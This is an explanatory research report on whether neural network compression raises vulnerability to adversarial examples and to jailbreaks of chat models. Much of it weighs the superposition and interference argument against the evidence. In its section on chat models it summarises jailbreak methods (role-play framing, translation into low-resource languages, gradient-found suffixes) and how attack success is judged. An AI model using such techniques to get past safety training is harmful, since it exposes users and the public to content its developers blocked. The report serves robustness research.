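# Neural network compression and vulnerability to adversarial attacks and jailbreaks

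## What compression is, what an attack is, and what is in dispute

Neural network compression makes a network smaller or reduces the computation it needs, while keeping most of what it can do. Engineers compress models so that they fit on phones, laptops and cheaper servers. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a network fail, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels that an image classifier mislabels, or a prompt that gets a chat model to help with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers disagree about whether a compressed model is easier to attack than the original.

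### Weights, widths and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. In a linear layer, the most common kind, each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the products. A neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and inputs 3 and 1 puts out 1.3. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers passed from layer to layer, called activations, depend on the input. A layer's width is the number of activations it puts out. A linear layer that takes in 4,096 activations and puts out 4,096 has a matrix, or table, of nearly 17 million weights. Linear layers hold about 99% of the parameters (all the numbers that training sets) in the language models that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out to shrink in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*.

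### Four ways to shrink a network

**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits. The full-precision model usually has 16 bits per weight. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest of 16 levels. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a rule that divides the largest absolute value in a group of weights by 8 and uses the result as the spacing between levels. For example, if the group is −0.80, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, the spacing is 0.10 and the levels run from −0.80 to 0.70. The weights become −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, and none moves by more than half the spacing. If the first weight were −8.0 instead, the spacing would grow to 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. AWQ refines this rule by scaling up, before rounding, the roughly 1% of weights that are multiplied by the largest activations, so that rounding distorts them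 less.

**Pruning** sets weights to zero or removes whole neurons or layers. The share of weights that are zero is the sparsity. Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero, which can go wrong when inputs differ greatly in size. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.1 and 0.5, and their inputs are typically about 20 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1, which shifts the output by about 2, while removing the 0.5 would shift it by only about 0.5. Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, therefore scores each weight by its size times the size of its input (2.0 and 0.5 here) and removes the lowest-scoring weights within each neuron. Inputs this uneven occur in large language models, where a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. On LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, removing half the weights by magnitude cut average accuracy on seven tests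 from 60.0% to 46.9%, while removing half with Wanda cut it to 54.2%. Graphics processors gain little from zeros scattered at random, so chip makers support a regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity, with two zeros in every group of four weights. Accuracy with Wanda was lower under this pattern, at 48.5%.

Measuring the typical size of the inputs requires running sample text, called calibration data, through the model. Wanda used 128 passages of ordinary web text. The choice of text could affect safety, because an activation that is large only when the model refuses a request will be small on text without refusals, and the weights that multiply it will score low.

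**Low-rank factorization** replaces one large matrix with the product of two thin ones. For example, the table with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9) holds nine numbers, but multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (1, 2, 3) reproduces it from six. Real weight matrices have this redundancy only approximately, so the engineer picks a rank r and approximates an m-by-k matrix by an m-by-r matrix times an r-by-k one. With m and k at 4,096 and r at 256, the two thin matrices together hold an eighth as many numbers as the original.

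These methods reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a "compressed model" may perform almost as well as the original or much worse. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) compares them on LLaMA-2-7B. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered average accuracy from 54.6% to 53.6%, while 2:4 pruning lowered it to 48.6%, even though quantization shrank the weights to a quarter of their original size and pruning only to half.

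**Distillation** trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing teacher, usually a larger one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers carry information too. A car looks more like a lorry than like a carrot. Say the teacher's scores for car, lorry and carrot are 6, 2 and 0. The standard conversion turns these into probabilities of 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%, and the last two are too small to teach the student much. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 4 first gives 63%, 23% and 14%. Training then pushes down the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's q:

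$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum is zero when the two match. A student that swapped lorry and carrot would still answer "car", but its loss would be about 0.045, so training would keep correcting it. In the original experiment on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when it learned alone and 74 when it learned from a large network that made 67 errors.

### Compressed models, small models and pressure in training

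This report distinguishes compressed networks, small networks, and the compression that happens during training, because writers on this subject often treat the first two as the same thing and also use "compression" for the third. *Compression pressure* here means any force, during or after training, that makes a network hold the same information in fewer parameters, bits or dimensions.

Some of that pressure exists before compression. A network may have to represent more properties of its input than a layer has dimensions, and it can do so by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Developers can also add pressure during training. They can remove weights gradually and retrain to recover the lost accuracy, as the survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes, or they can train with the rounding already in place.

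To compress a finished model, an engineer rounds or deletes the weights of a network that already works and, if it is a chat model, has already had safety training. Because the original still exists, anyone can run the same attack on both versions and attribute any difference to the compression.

A model that its developers built small from the start has no such twin. It differs from a larger one in width, often in training data, and perhaps in how much safety training it received, and any of these could explain why it is easier or harder to attack. Nor do equal file sizes make two models alike. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, compared two open models from the Qwen2.5 family, one with 1.5 billion parameters squeezed to 4 bits and one with 0.5 billion at full precision. By simple arithmetic the weights take up about 0.75 and 1 gigabyte. On a composite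 of ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness tests the quantized model scored 63.9% and the small one 51.2%. (The composite is a rough instrument: it also puts the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at 55.2%, well below the 1.5-billion one.)

Distilled models are a borderline case of compression, because the student is a new network but much of its behaviour comes from the teacher. Developers who lack the resources to train a student from scratch now often prune the teacher first, then distill the original model into the pruned one. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) classifies this sequence as compression.

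### Attacks on classifiers

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, even though the right answer stays the same. The perturbation budget is the limit on the size of that change. For images, it usually caps the change to every colour value in every pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, allows a change of up to 8 on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset and up to 4 on the larger ones of ImageNet.

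The attacker looks for the change within the budget that does the most harm. Training computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error (the gradient), then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker who has a copy of the network can do the same calculation for the pixels and adjust them to increase the error. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point inside the budget and shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the error. It then moves any pixel that has passed its limit back to that limit (the "projection") and repeats the process. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used steps of 2 within a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10. Even a cruder attack with a single large step cut an ordinary digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to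 6.4%, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It can overestimate the model's robustness but not underestimate it, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack scored 56.1% against the single-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Compression can make the overestimate worse. If a network rounds its inputs or activations, its error changes only in jumps, and the gradient between jumps is zero. PGD then has no gradient to guide its search, even if adversarial examples are close by. This is called gradient masking, and Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients from their leaderboard because of it.

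### Attacks on chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and the like. A jailbreak is a prompt written or optimized to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. The attacker may wrap the request in a role-play, translate it into a language with little training data, or append a string of characters found by gradient search. Jailbreaks normally have no perturbation budget, so the attacker can use any prompt.

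The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge is almost always a program: a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the job, or another language model with scoring instructions. The choice of judge can change the rate greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave three models 50 harmful requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 were the request translated back into English.

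The number of tries also affects the results. Studies commonly count a request as broken if any of several responses passes the judge, and an attack that works once in a hundred independent tries will work at least once in 90 tries about 60% of the time. Even better judges make errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human votes on 596 responses. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the real successes, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was not a success. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes. Compressed models are hard for any of these judges to assess, because a damaged model may ramble without refusing or helping, and a phrase-matching judge will count that as a success for the attacker.

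An attack success rate also doesn't distinguish a model that never refused reliably from one whose refusals fail under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by testing each harmful request both plainly and inside a jailbreak. Across eight open models, unsafe responses rose from 11.1% without a jailbreak to 18.7% with one. Three of the eight gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, possibly because they could not interpret the disguised requests.

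### The question

Any damage to a network makes it worse at most things, including, for a chat model, refusing harmful requests. If pruning lowers a model's accuracy by a fifth across the board and its refusals by a fifth too, the lost refusals are just part of the general decline. Compression would have a separate effect on security if a 4-bit model answered exam questions as well as before but jailbreaks worked on it twice as often. The question is whether compression raises vulnerability by more than it lowers general ability, and whether it does so systematically across models, methods and attacks, and more strongly as compression gets heavier. A single 4-bit model that breaks easily isn't enough to show this, because the cause could be a quirk of that model.

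It is hard to tell whether compression reduces safety more than general ability, because the two losses have no common unit and general ability includes several skills. Von Rad and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-8B, with half its weights removed by Wanda, kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but 40% on reasoning tests. They also found that retained performance is a poor guide to retained safety, so each has to be measured separately. The cleanest comparison would be between a compressed and an uncompressed model of equal ability. Safety can also be overestimated, because a model too damaged to follow a jailbreak will look secure. Maple and colleagues warn that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

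There are three arguments that compression pressure makes networks easier to attack. The interference argument is that features sharing too few dimensions interfere with one another, and an attacker can trigger this interference deliberately. The compressibility argument is that networks whose weights are dominated by a few neurons or directions are easy to compress, but may also magnify small input changes along those directions. The Lipschitz constant bounds this magnification. The capacity argument, from Mądry and colleagues, is that a robust network needs more parameters because a boundary that keeps every slightly altered input on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the clean inputs.

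Other researchers hold that compression can protect a model, since deleting weights and rounding numbers may remove the small sensitivities that attacks rely on. Some think compression is largely incidental. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantization alongside random noise and hardware faults as generic disturbances that may be enough to degrade safety behaviour, which would make weak safety training the underlying problem. If so, random noise of about the same size as the rounding error should do about as much harm as the rounding, which can be tested.

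## The argument that packing features together creates interference

A network that classifies photographs has to detect fur, wheels, water and thousands of other properties of its input, which researchers call features. Much research on the inner workings of networks assumes that a layer represents each feature as a direction in its activations, so the further the activations extend in the "fur" direction, the more fur the network has detected. A layer with 512 activations can fit at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more features than that in the layer has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too.

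According to the interference argument, an attacker can add up many of these slight effects, and compression helps the attacker because fitting the same features into fewer dimensions makes them overlap more.

### How small overlaps add up

Suppose that feature i has direction $v_i$, of length 1, and is active with strength $a_i$. The layer's activations h are the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its strength. A later layer reads feature j by measuring how far h extends along $v_j$:

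$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is the interference. The overlap $v_i \cdot v_j$ is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

On ordinary inputs the sum stays small because most features are inactive. Suppose feature j overlaps with 1,000 others by 0.05 each, half of them positively and half negatively. A photograph that activates ten of these at strength 1 adds ten contributions of plus or minus 0.05, which partly cancel and typically leave an error of about 0.16. A network can remove errors of that size by subtracting a small constant and replacing any negative result with zero (a ReLU). But an attacker can change all 1,000 features by only 0.02 each, matching the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap. The contributions then all add up without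 cancelling, giving 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1.0, as much as if feature j were fully active. The attacker doesn't need to know what the features are, because the gradient gives the right signs.

An attacker can shift a feature's readout further when more features are packed into each dimension. Suppose M features are spread evenly over m dimensions, and the attacker's budget limits the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The best attack on one feature changes each input in proportion to that input's overlap with the feature, which shifts the readout by √(M/m) times the budget. Without overlap, the shift equals the budget, so packing four features into each dimension doubles the shift an attacker can cause with the same budget.

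### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network receives five numbers and must identify which is largest. Each number is assigned one of five unit-length directions, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and all other pairs have a dot product of −0.81. The network sees only the two-dimensional sum of the directions, each multiplied by its number, and picks the direction with the largest readout.

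For the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) the readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network correctly picks class 0, which leads its neighbour, class 1, by 0.69. A unit increase in any input raises readout 1 relative to readout 0 by the overlap of that input's direction with direction 1 minus its overlap with direction 0. For the five inputs, these differences form the vector (−0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0, −1.12). The most efficient attack changes the inputs in proportion to this vector. Since the vector has length 1.86, closing the gap takes a change of length 0.69 / 1.86, or about 0.37, which is (−0.14, +0.14, +0.22, 0, −0.22).

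At that point readouts 0 and 1 are both 0.65, and the slightest further push makes the network answer "class 1". But the input is now (0.86, 0.14, 0.22, 0, −0.22), so class 0 is still the right answer by a wide margin. Nearly three quarters of the shift came from inputs 2 and 4, which have nothing to do with either class. (If inputs can't fall below zero, the attack needs a budget of about 0.47 but still works.)

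With five dimensions, the directions can all be at right angles, so inputs 2, 3 and 4 no longer affect the network's choice between classes 0 and 1. To make the network tie between them, the attacker has to lower input 0 by 0.5 and raise input 1 by 0.5, which takes a budget of about 0.71. The two inputs are then equal, so the true label is tied too. Any further push makes class 1 the correct answer, so this network has no adversarial examples.

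### Toy networks that learn to overlap

The idea that attackers exploit interference goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When every feature was always active, the networks stored only as many features as the layer had dimensions and ignored the rest, but when most features were zero most of the time, they stored more features in overlapping directions. More training data would not prevent the overlap, because it is the best solution to the task even with unlimited data.

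Elhage and colleagues then attacked the networks with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. In the sparsest cases, where the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, these attacks were hard to find by gradient search, a small-scale example of gradient masking. The researchers therefore calculated the attacks directly from the overlaps between features. They hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real models comes from superposition, since other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

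One weakness of the experiment is that making features sparser changes the data as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated it with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a gradient attack that first adds a little noise to get around the masking. They pointed out that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a network look safer, because more of its ReLUs are inactive, but they found that vulnerability still rose with superposition.

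In one exception, vulnerability dropped for a while when the features settled into opposite pairs, even though an overlap of −1 is the largest possible in magnitude. This arrangement may be safer because a feature pointing the opposite way can only lower the other's readout, and the ReLU cuts off anything below zero. A network's vulnerability depends on how its features are arranged as well as how much they overlap.

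### Predicting attacks from the arrangement

If attacks exploit interference, we should be able to predict them from the directions alone. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using a task much like the five-number example. The input holds evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions and reads k scores from them. Because a rule determines the right answer, they could recompute it after each attack and discard any attack that had changed the correct class, which nobody can do exactly with photographs.

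In a linear network the change that best raises the score of a target class t over the true class s is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that carries the input into the bottleneck, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Each unit of change contributes a fixed amount to the difference in scores, and a change of limited length does most when it is proportional to those amounts. This is the calculation from the five-number example in general form.

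Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD, the standard attack, and measured the cosine similarity between the changes it found and those the formula predicted. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored about 0.

This agreement is weak evidence, because an attack that follows gradients could hardly find anything else. In a linear network, the gradient of the score difference is the same everywhere and equals the formula. A better test uses attacks without access to the gradient. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, an attack that estimates the gradient by trying small changes reached a similarity of 0.79, and one that searches at random and keeps what works reached 0.55. Both are far from zero, so the weakness comes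 from the network and not just from one kind of attack.

The stronger evidence comes from removing the overlap. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any budget tried. In another experiment, the researchers forced a single class to stay at right angles to the others. Attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

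Independent researchers repeated the toy experiments in the summer of 2026. They trained the networks for longer and attacked them with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts, a setting that the original paper describes but its released code lacks. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, in both versions.

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Repeat, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Repeat, 5 dimensions |
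|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy falls as you go down each column, and crowding clearly causes most of the drop. The lower rows also have more classes, and so more wrong answers to push the network toward, which could explain some of it. But robust accuracy was 11% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions (19% and 71% in the repeat). Stevinson and colleagues also concluded that extra width helps when the crowding stays the same, but in the repeat, this held only at four classes per dimension.

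The repeat also weakened the comparison with random changes. Most random changes fail as attacks, so it is fairer to compare PGD with the ones that succeed. Their similarity to the formula was 0.64 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.21 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. PGD still agreed with the formula much better, at essentially 1.00.

### Why an attack on one network works on another

An adversarial attack designed for one network often fools a separately trained one, which has long been a puzzle. The interference argument offers an explanation. Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change how much they overlap, so two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation have exactly the same best attacks.

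Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement through the training data. When the classes were active independently, separate training runs produced unrelated arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were active in fixed pairs, 33% transferred. When the data placed all the classes in a ring, with neighbours tending to be active together, the runs converged on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. In the repeat, the three conditions ranked in the same order, but the rates were different.

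The two groups differ on how the data shapes the arrangement of features. In the original account, a network moves classes that are often active together to right angles so that they interfere less. In the repeat, this happened only when the network had enough dimensions, and with too few, such pairs collapsed onto almost the same direction. Stronger compression can therefore change which features overlap as well as how much, and two equally compressed networks may have different weak points.

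### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

The formula covers only a linear network, but real classifiers have many layers between the pixels and the final scores. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which apply the design of language models to patches of an image, and put a narrow layer just before the final scores. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this bottleneck had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions.

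They described each successful attack with two lists. The first shows how strongly the altered pixels pushed each class's score up or down. The second, computed only from the final layer's weights, shows how much each class's direction overlaps with a move from the true class to the wrong one. For example, an attack that got a truck classified as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The researchers left the true and wrong classes out of both lists because those would match automatically. The correlation between the lists was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

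Some of this fall comes from the measurement itself. Both lists are computed from movements inside the same bottleneck, using the same class directions. In a plane there are few ways to move toward the wrong class, so the lists almost have to match, whereas in ten dimensions an attack can move in many other directions at the same time. The correlation shows that interference shapes the attacks on a narrow classifier, but not that it makes them succeed more often.

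The answer to that question is clearer in the same experiments. The next table covers the CIFAR-10 transformers under PGD with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 colour scale. Corrupted images have blur, noise or simulated weather, with no attacker involved. The last column is calculated from the two accuracy columns before it.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap | Accuracy, corrupted images | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers lost to the attack |
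|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 50.2% | 57.6% | 11.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 66.5% | 78.2% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 74.8% | 87.5% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 77.2% | 89.1% | 13.8% | 85% |

Average overlap falls by four fifths from the first row to the last, yet the attack works about equally well throughout. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that lost capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on corrupted images falls along with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack barely changes. The same results are a problem for the interference argument. If overlap between classes were the main reason these classifiers fail, the widest bottleneck should have protected its classifier, and it didn't. The attack may have been too strong to reveal a difference between the models, in which case a smaller budget would show one. Interference in earlier layers,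 which the bottleneck doesn't control, may also have been enough to break all four.

A transformer that gets only 58% of clean images right is a poor model for comparison, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, an older design based on image filters, which kept between 94.5% and 97.2% accuracy at every width. The correlation between the two lists again fell as the bottleneck widened, from 0.80 to 0.33, so a loss of clean accuracy doesn't explain the structure of the attacks. Here too, the researchers examined what the attacks look like, not how often they work.

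Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and in a full-sized classifier that may be something other than superposition.

### Compression that happens during training

Ordinary training settings can create the conditions for interference even in a network built without a bottleneck. Weight decay, a routine part of training, pulls all weights toward zero, which tends to concentrate the activations in fewer directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers without a bottleneck and counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in a 384-dimensional layer. The number fell from 29 with weak decay to 6 with decay twenty times stronger. The correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79, most steeply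 around the point where the number of effective dimensions fell below the number of classes, which was ten.

Methods of compressing a finished network should differ in how much overlap they add. Removing whole neurons or replacing a matrix with a low-rank product reduces the number of dimensions, as does designing the network narrow from the start, so the argument predicts more interference in all these cases. Rounding weights to 4 bits keeps the number of dimensions the same and should turn each direction only slightly, so the argument predicts little change. Deleting scattered weights could raise or lower the overlap, depending on which weights are deleted. The argument is least informative about quantization and scattered pruning, which are among the most common ways to compress chat models.

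Even where compression does remove dimensions, how an attack works depends on the arrangement of the classes as well as the number of dimensions left. Stevinson and colleagues describe two networks that each place three classes in a plane. In one, the third class lies midway between the first two, and an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't involve it. In the other, the third class points elsewhere in the same plane, and the same attack uses it heavily. The next section covers accounts based on low-rank weights alone, which don't distinguish between these two networks.

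### What adversarial training does to the packing

If overlap causes vulnerability, then making a network robust should reduce the overlap. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs paired with their correct labels. Elhage and colleagues tried a version of this on their toy networks and found that it reduced superposition, but removing superposition completely required training on attacks 80% as large as the input.

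Gorton and Lewis made toy networks robust by training them on an even mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary network had twice as much interference on average as the robust one. The robust networks also resisted attack better than their level of superposition would predict, another sign that the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

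They then looked at versions of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, with different degrees of adversarial training. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust models more accurately than those of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust models ignore fine detail in the image, so their activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to rebuild whether or not any directions overlap.

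A second result fits the idea of many small pushes. PGD raised the number of active dictionary entries in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while a cruder one-step attack raised it only to 128. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may need more entries to represent unusual activations, whatever their cause. The ResNet-18 experiments also varied only robustness and measured superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed, which is the test the argument most needs.

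Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a less tidy pattern. They also started from sparse autoencoders, but they counted *effective features*. If $p_i$ is the share of all activation that goes to dictionary entry i, the count is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four entries with equal shares count as 4, but if one takes 70% of the activation and the other three take 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a result above 1 means that features must share dimensions. On toy networks, where the actual packing is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

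Robustness does not always require less packing. When Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained networks of many widths on tasks of varying difficulty, the number of effective features fell in some cases and rose in others. In small networks, it fell by up to 60% when the task was to distinguish ten classes, but as much as doubled when there were only two. Single-layer networks lost features when they had 8 neurons and gained them when they had 512. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the late layers. The growth in the late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width.

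Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. It certainly contradicts the simplest version, in which a robust network always has fewer features. But the measure counts features and ignores the angles between them. The rises are relative to the ordinary network, so a wide layer with spare neurons could double its features without any of them overlapping. The features could also become more safely arranged as their number grows.

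The two ResNet-18 studies may not conflict either. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the same network has much less spare capacity on ImageNet. Bereska and colleagues' reasoning implies that adversarial training should remove features in that case, and the autoencoder results on ImageNet suggest that it does.

The finding most relevant to compression is that wide networks became robust by adding features, while narrow ones did so by giving features up. If that holds for larger models, compression wouldn't necessarily make a network fragile, but making a compressed network robust would mean giving up more of its features. The evidence is still limited. The researchers report several patterns they can't explain, such as feature counts that rise under mild adversarial training but fall below their starting point under stronger training, and they leave the question of cause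 and effect open.

### Are real networks packed at all?

In October 2026, Cammarata raised a more basic objection in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He argued that the field had misread evidence that had long led researchers to believe in superposition. Part of that evidence was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, as with a famous neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In InceptionV1, the classifier used in much of the early work, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons to design flaws rather than a shortage of neurons. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have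 one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

Others have reached similar conclusions about language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do. Owen Lewis, who co-wrote it, had argued a year earlier that adversarial examples *are* superposition. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

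The interference argument is weak if networks hardly pack features together. However, *Superposition Is Not "Just" Neuron Polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) distinguishes between a neuron having one meaning and a direction having no overlap with others. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Part 2* of their work that each neuron adds a fixed direction, multiplied by its activation, to a set of activations that all the layers share. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they studied, has about 459,000 such neurons across its 32 layers but only 4,096 dimensions in these shared activations, so the neurons' directions would have to overlap even if every neuron had exactly one meaning.

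Many of those neurons may write related information, in which case the overlap could be harmless. That explanation doesn't work for the output layer. Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 possible words and word pieces from 4,096 dimensions, as Stevinson and colleagues point out, and most of those words are unrelated.

The 1% figure also comes from sampled cases, not attacks. Shone and Dunlap confirm that a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These uses rarely collide in ordinary text because they rarely come up together. The interference argument rests on the same observation, plus the claim that an attacker can make them come up together. The figure would count against this argument only if the neurons stayed just as clean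 on inputs optimized to make the uses collide.

Making models larger may not remove interference. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each word or word piece to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. When more neurons are active at once, there are more chances for interference, although larger models may also have more dimensions to keep them apart.

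The clean-neuron findings are a bigger problem for the evidence from sparse autoencoders. Gorton and Lewis, like Bereska and colleagues, treat the dictionary entries as the network's real features. If neurons are the better units, it is unclear what changes in those dictionaries imply about packing. The toy experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose the features themselves.

The two versions of InceptionV1 would make a good test of the interference argument. They have the same size and training data, but some neurons that mix unrelated features in one version respond to a single feature in the other. If PGD fooled the second version just as easily, mixed neurons would be an unlikely cause of InceptionV1's vulnerability. If the second version resisted the attack much better, that would be the first direct evidence for the argument from a full-sized network, although the design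 changes could have helped in other ways too.

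## The argument that compressible weights magnify small changes

The compressibility argument, unlike the interference argument, is based only on a network's weights. A network is easy to prune or factorize when a few neurons or directions dominate each layer. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) argues that this concentration also helps an attacker, who can use the whole perturbation budget on those few neurons or directions.

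### Even and concentrated weights

If an attacker adds a small change a to the input x of a linear layer with weight matrix W, the layer outputs Wx + Wa, so the damage depends on how long Wa is compared with Wx.

Every matrix has a set of input directions, at right angles to one another, that it stretches or shrinks by fixed factors called singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples any change to the first input and does not scale changes to the second, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The largest singular value, called the operator norm, is the most that the layer can magnify any change. The Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

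Suppose that two 100-by-100 matrices both have a Frobenius norm of 10. The "even" matrix has 100 singular values of 1, while the "concentrated" matrix has four singular values of 5 and 96 of zero, so the squares sum to 100 in both cases. The concentrated matrix is highly compressible, since two thin matrices with 800 numbers in total reproduce its 10,000 weights exactly. Dropping any singular value from the even matrix introduces some error.

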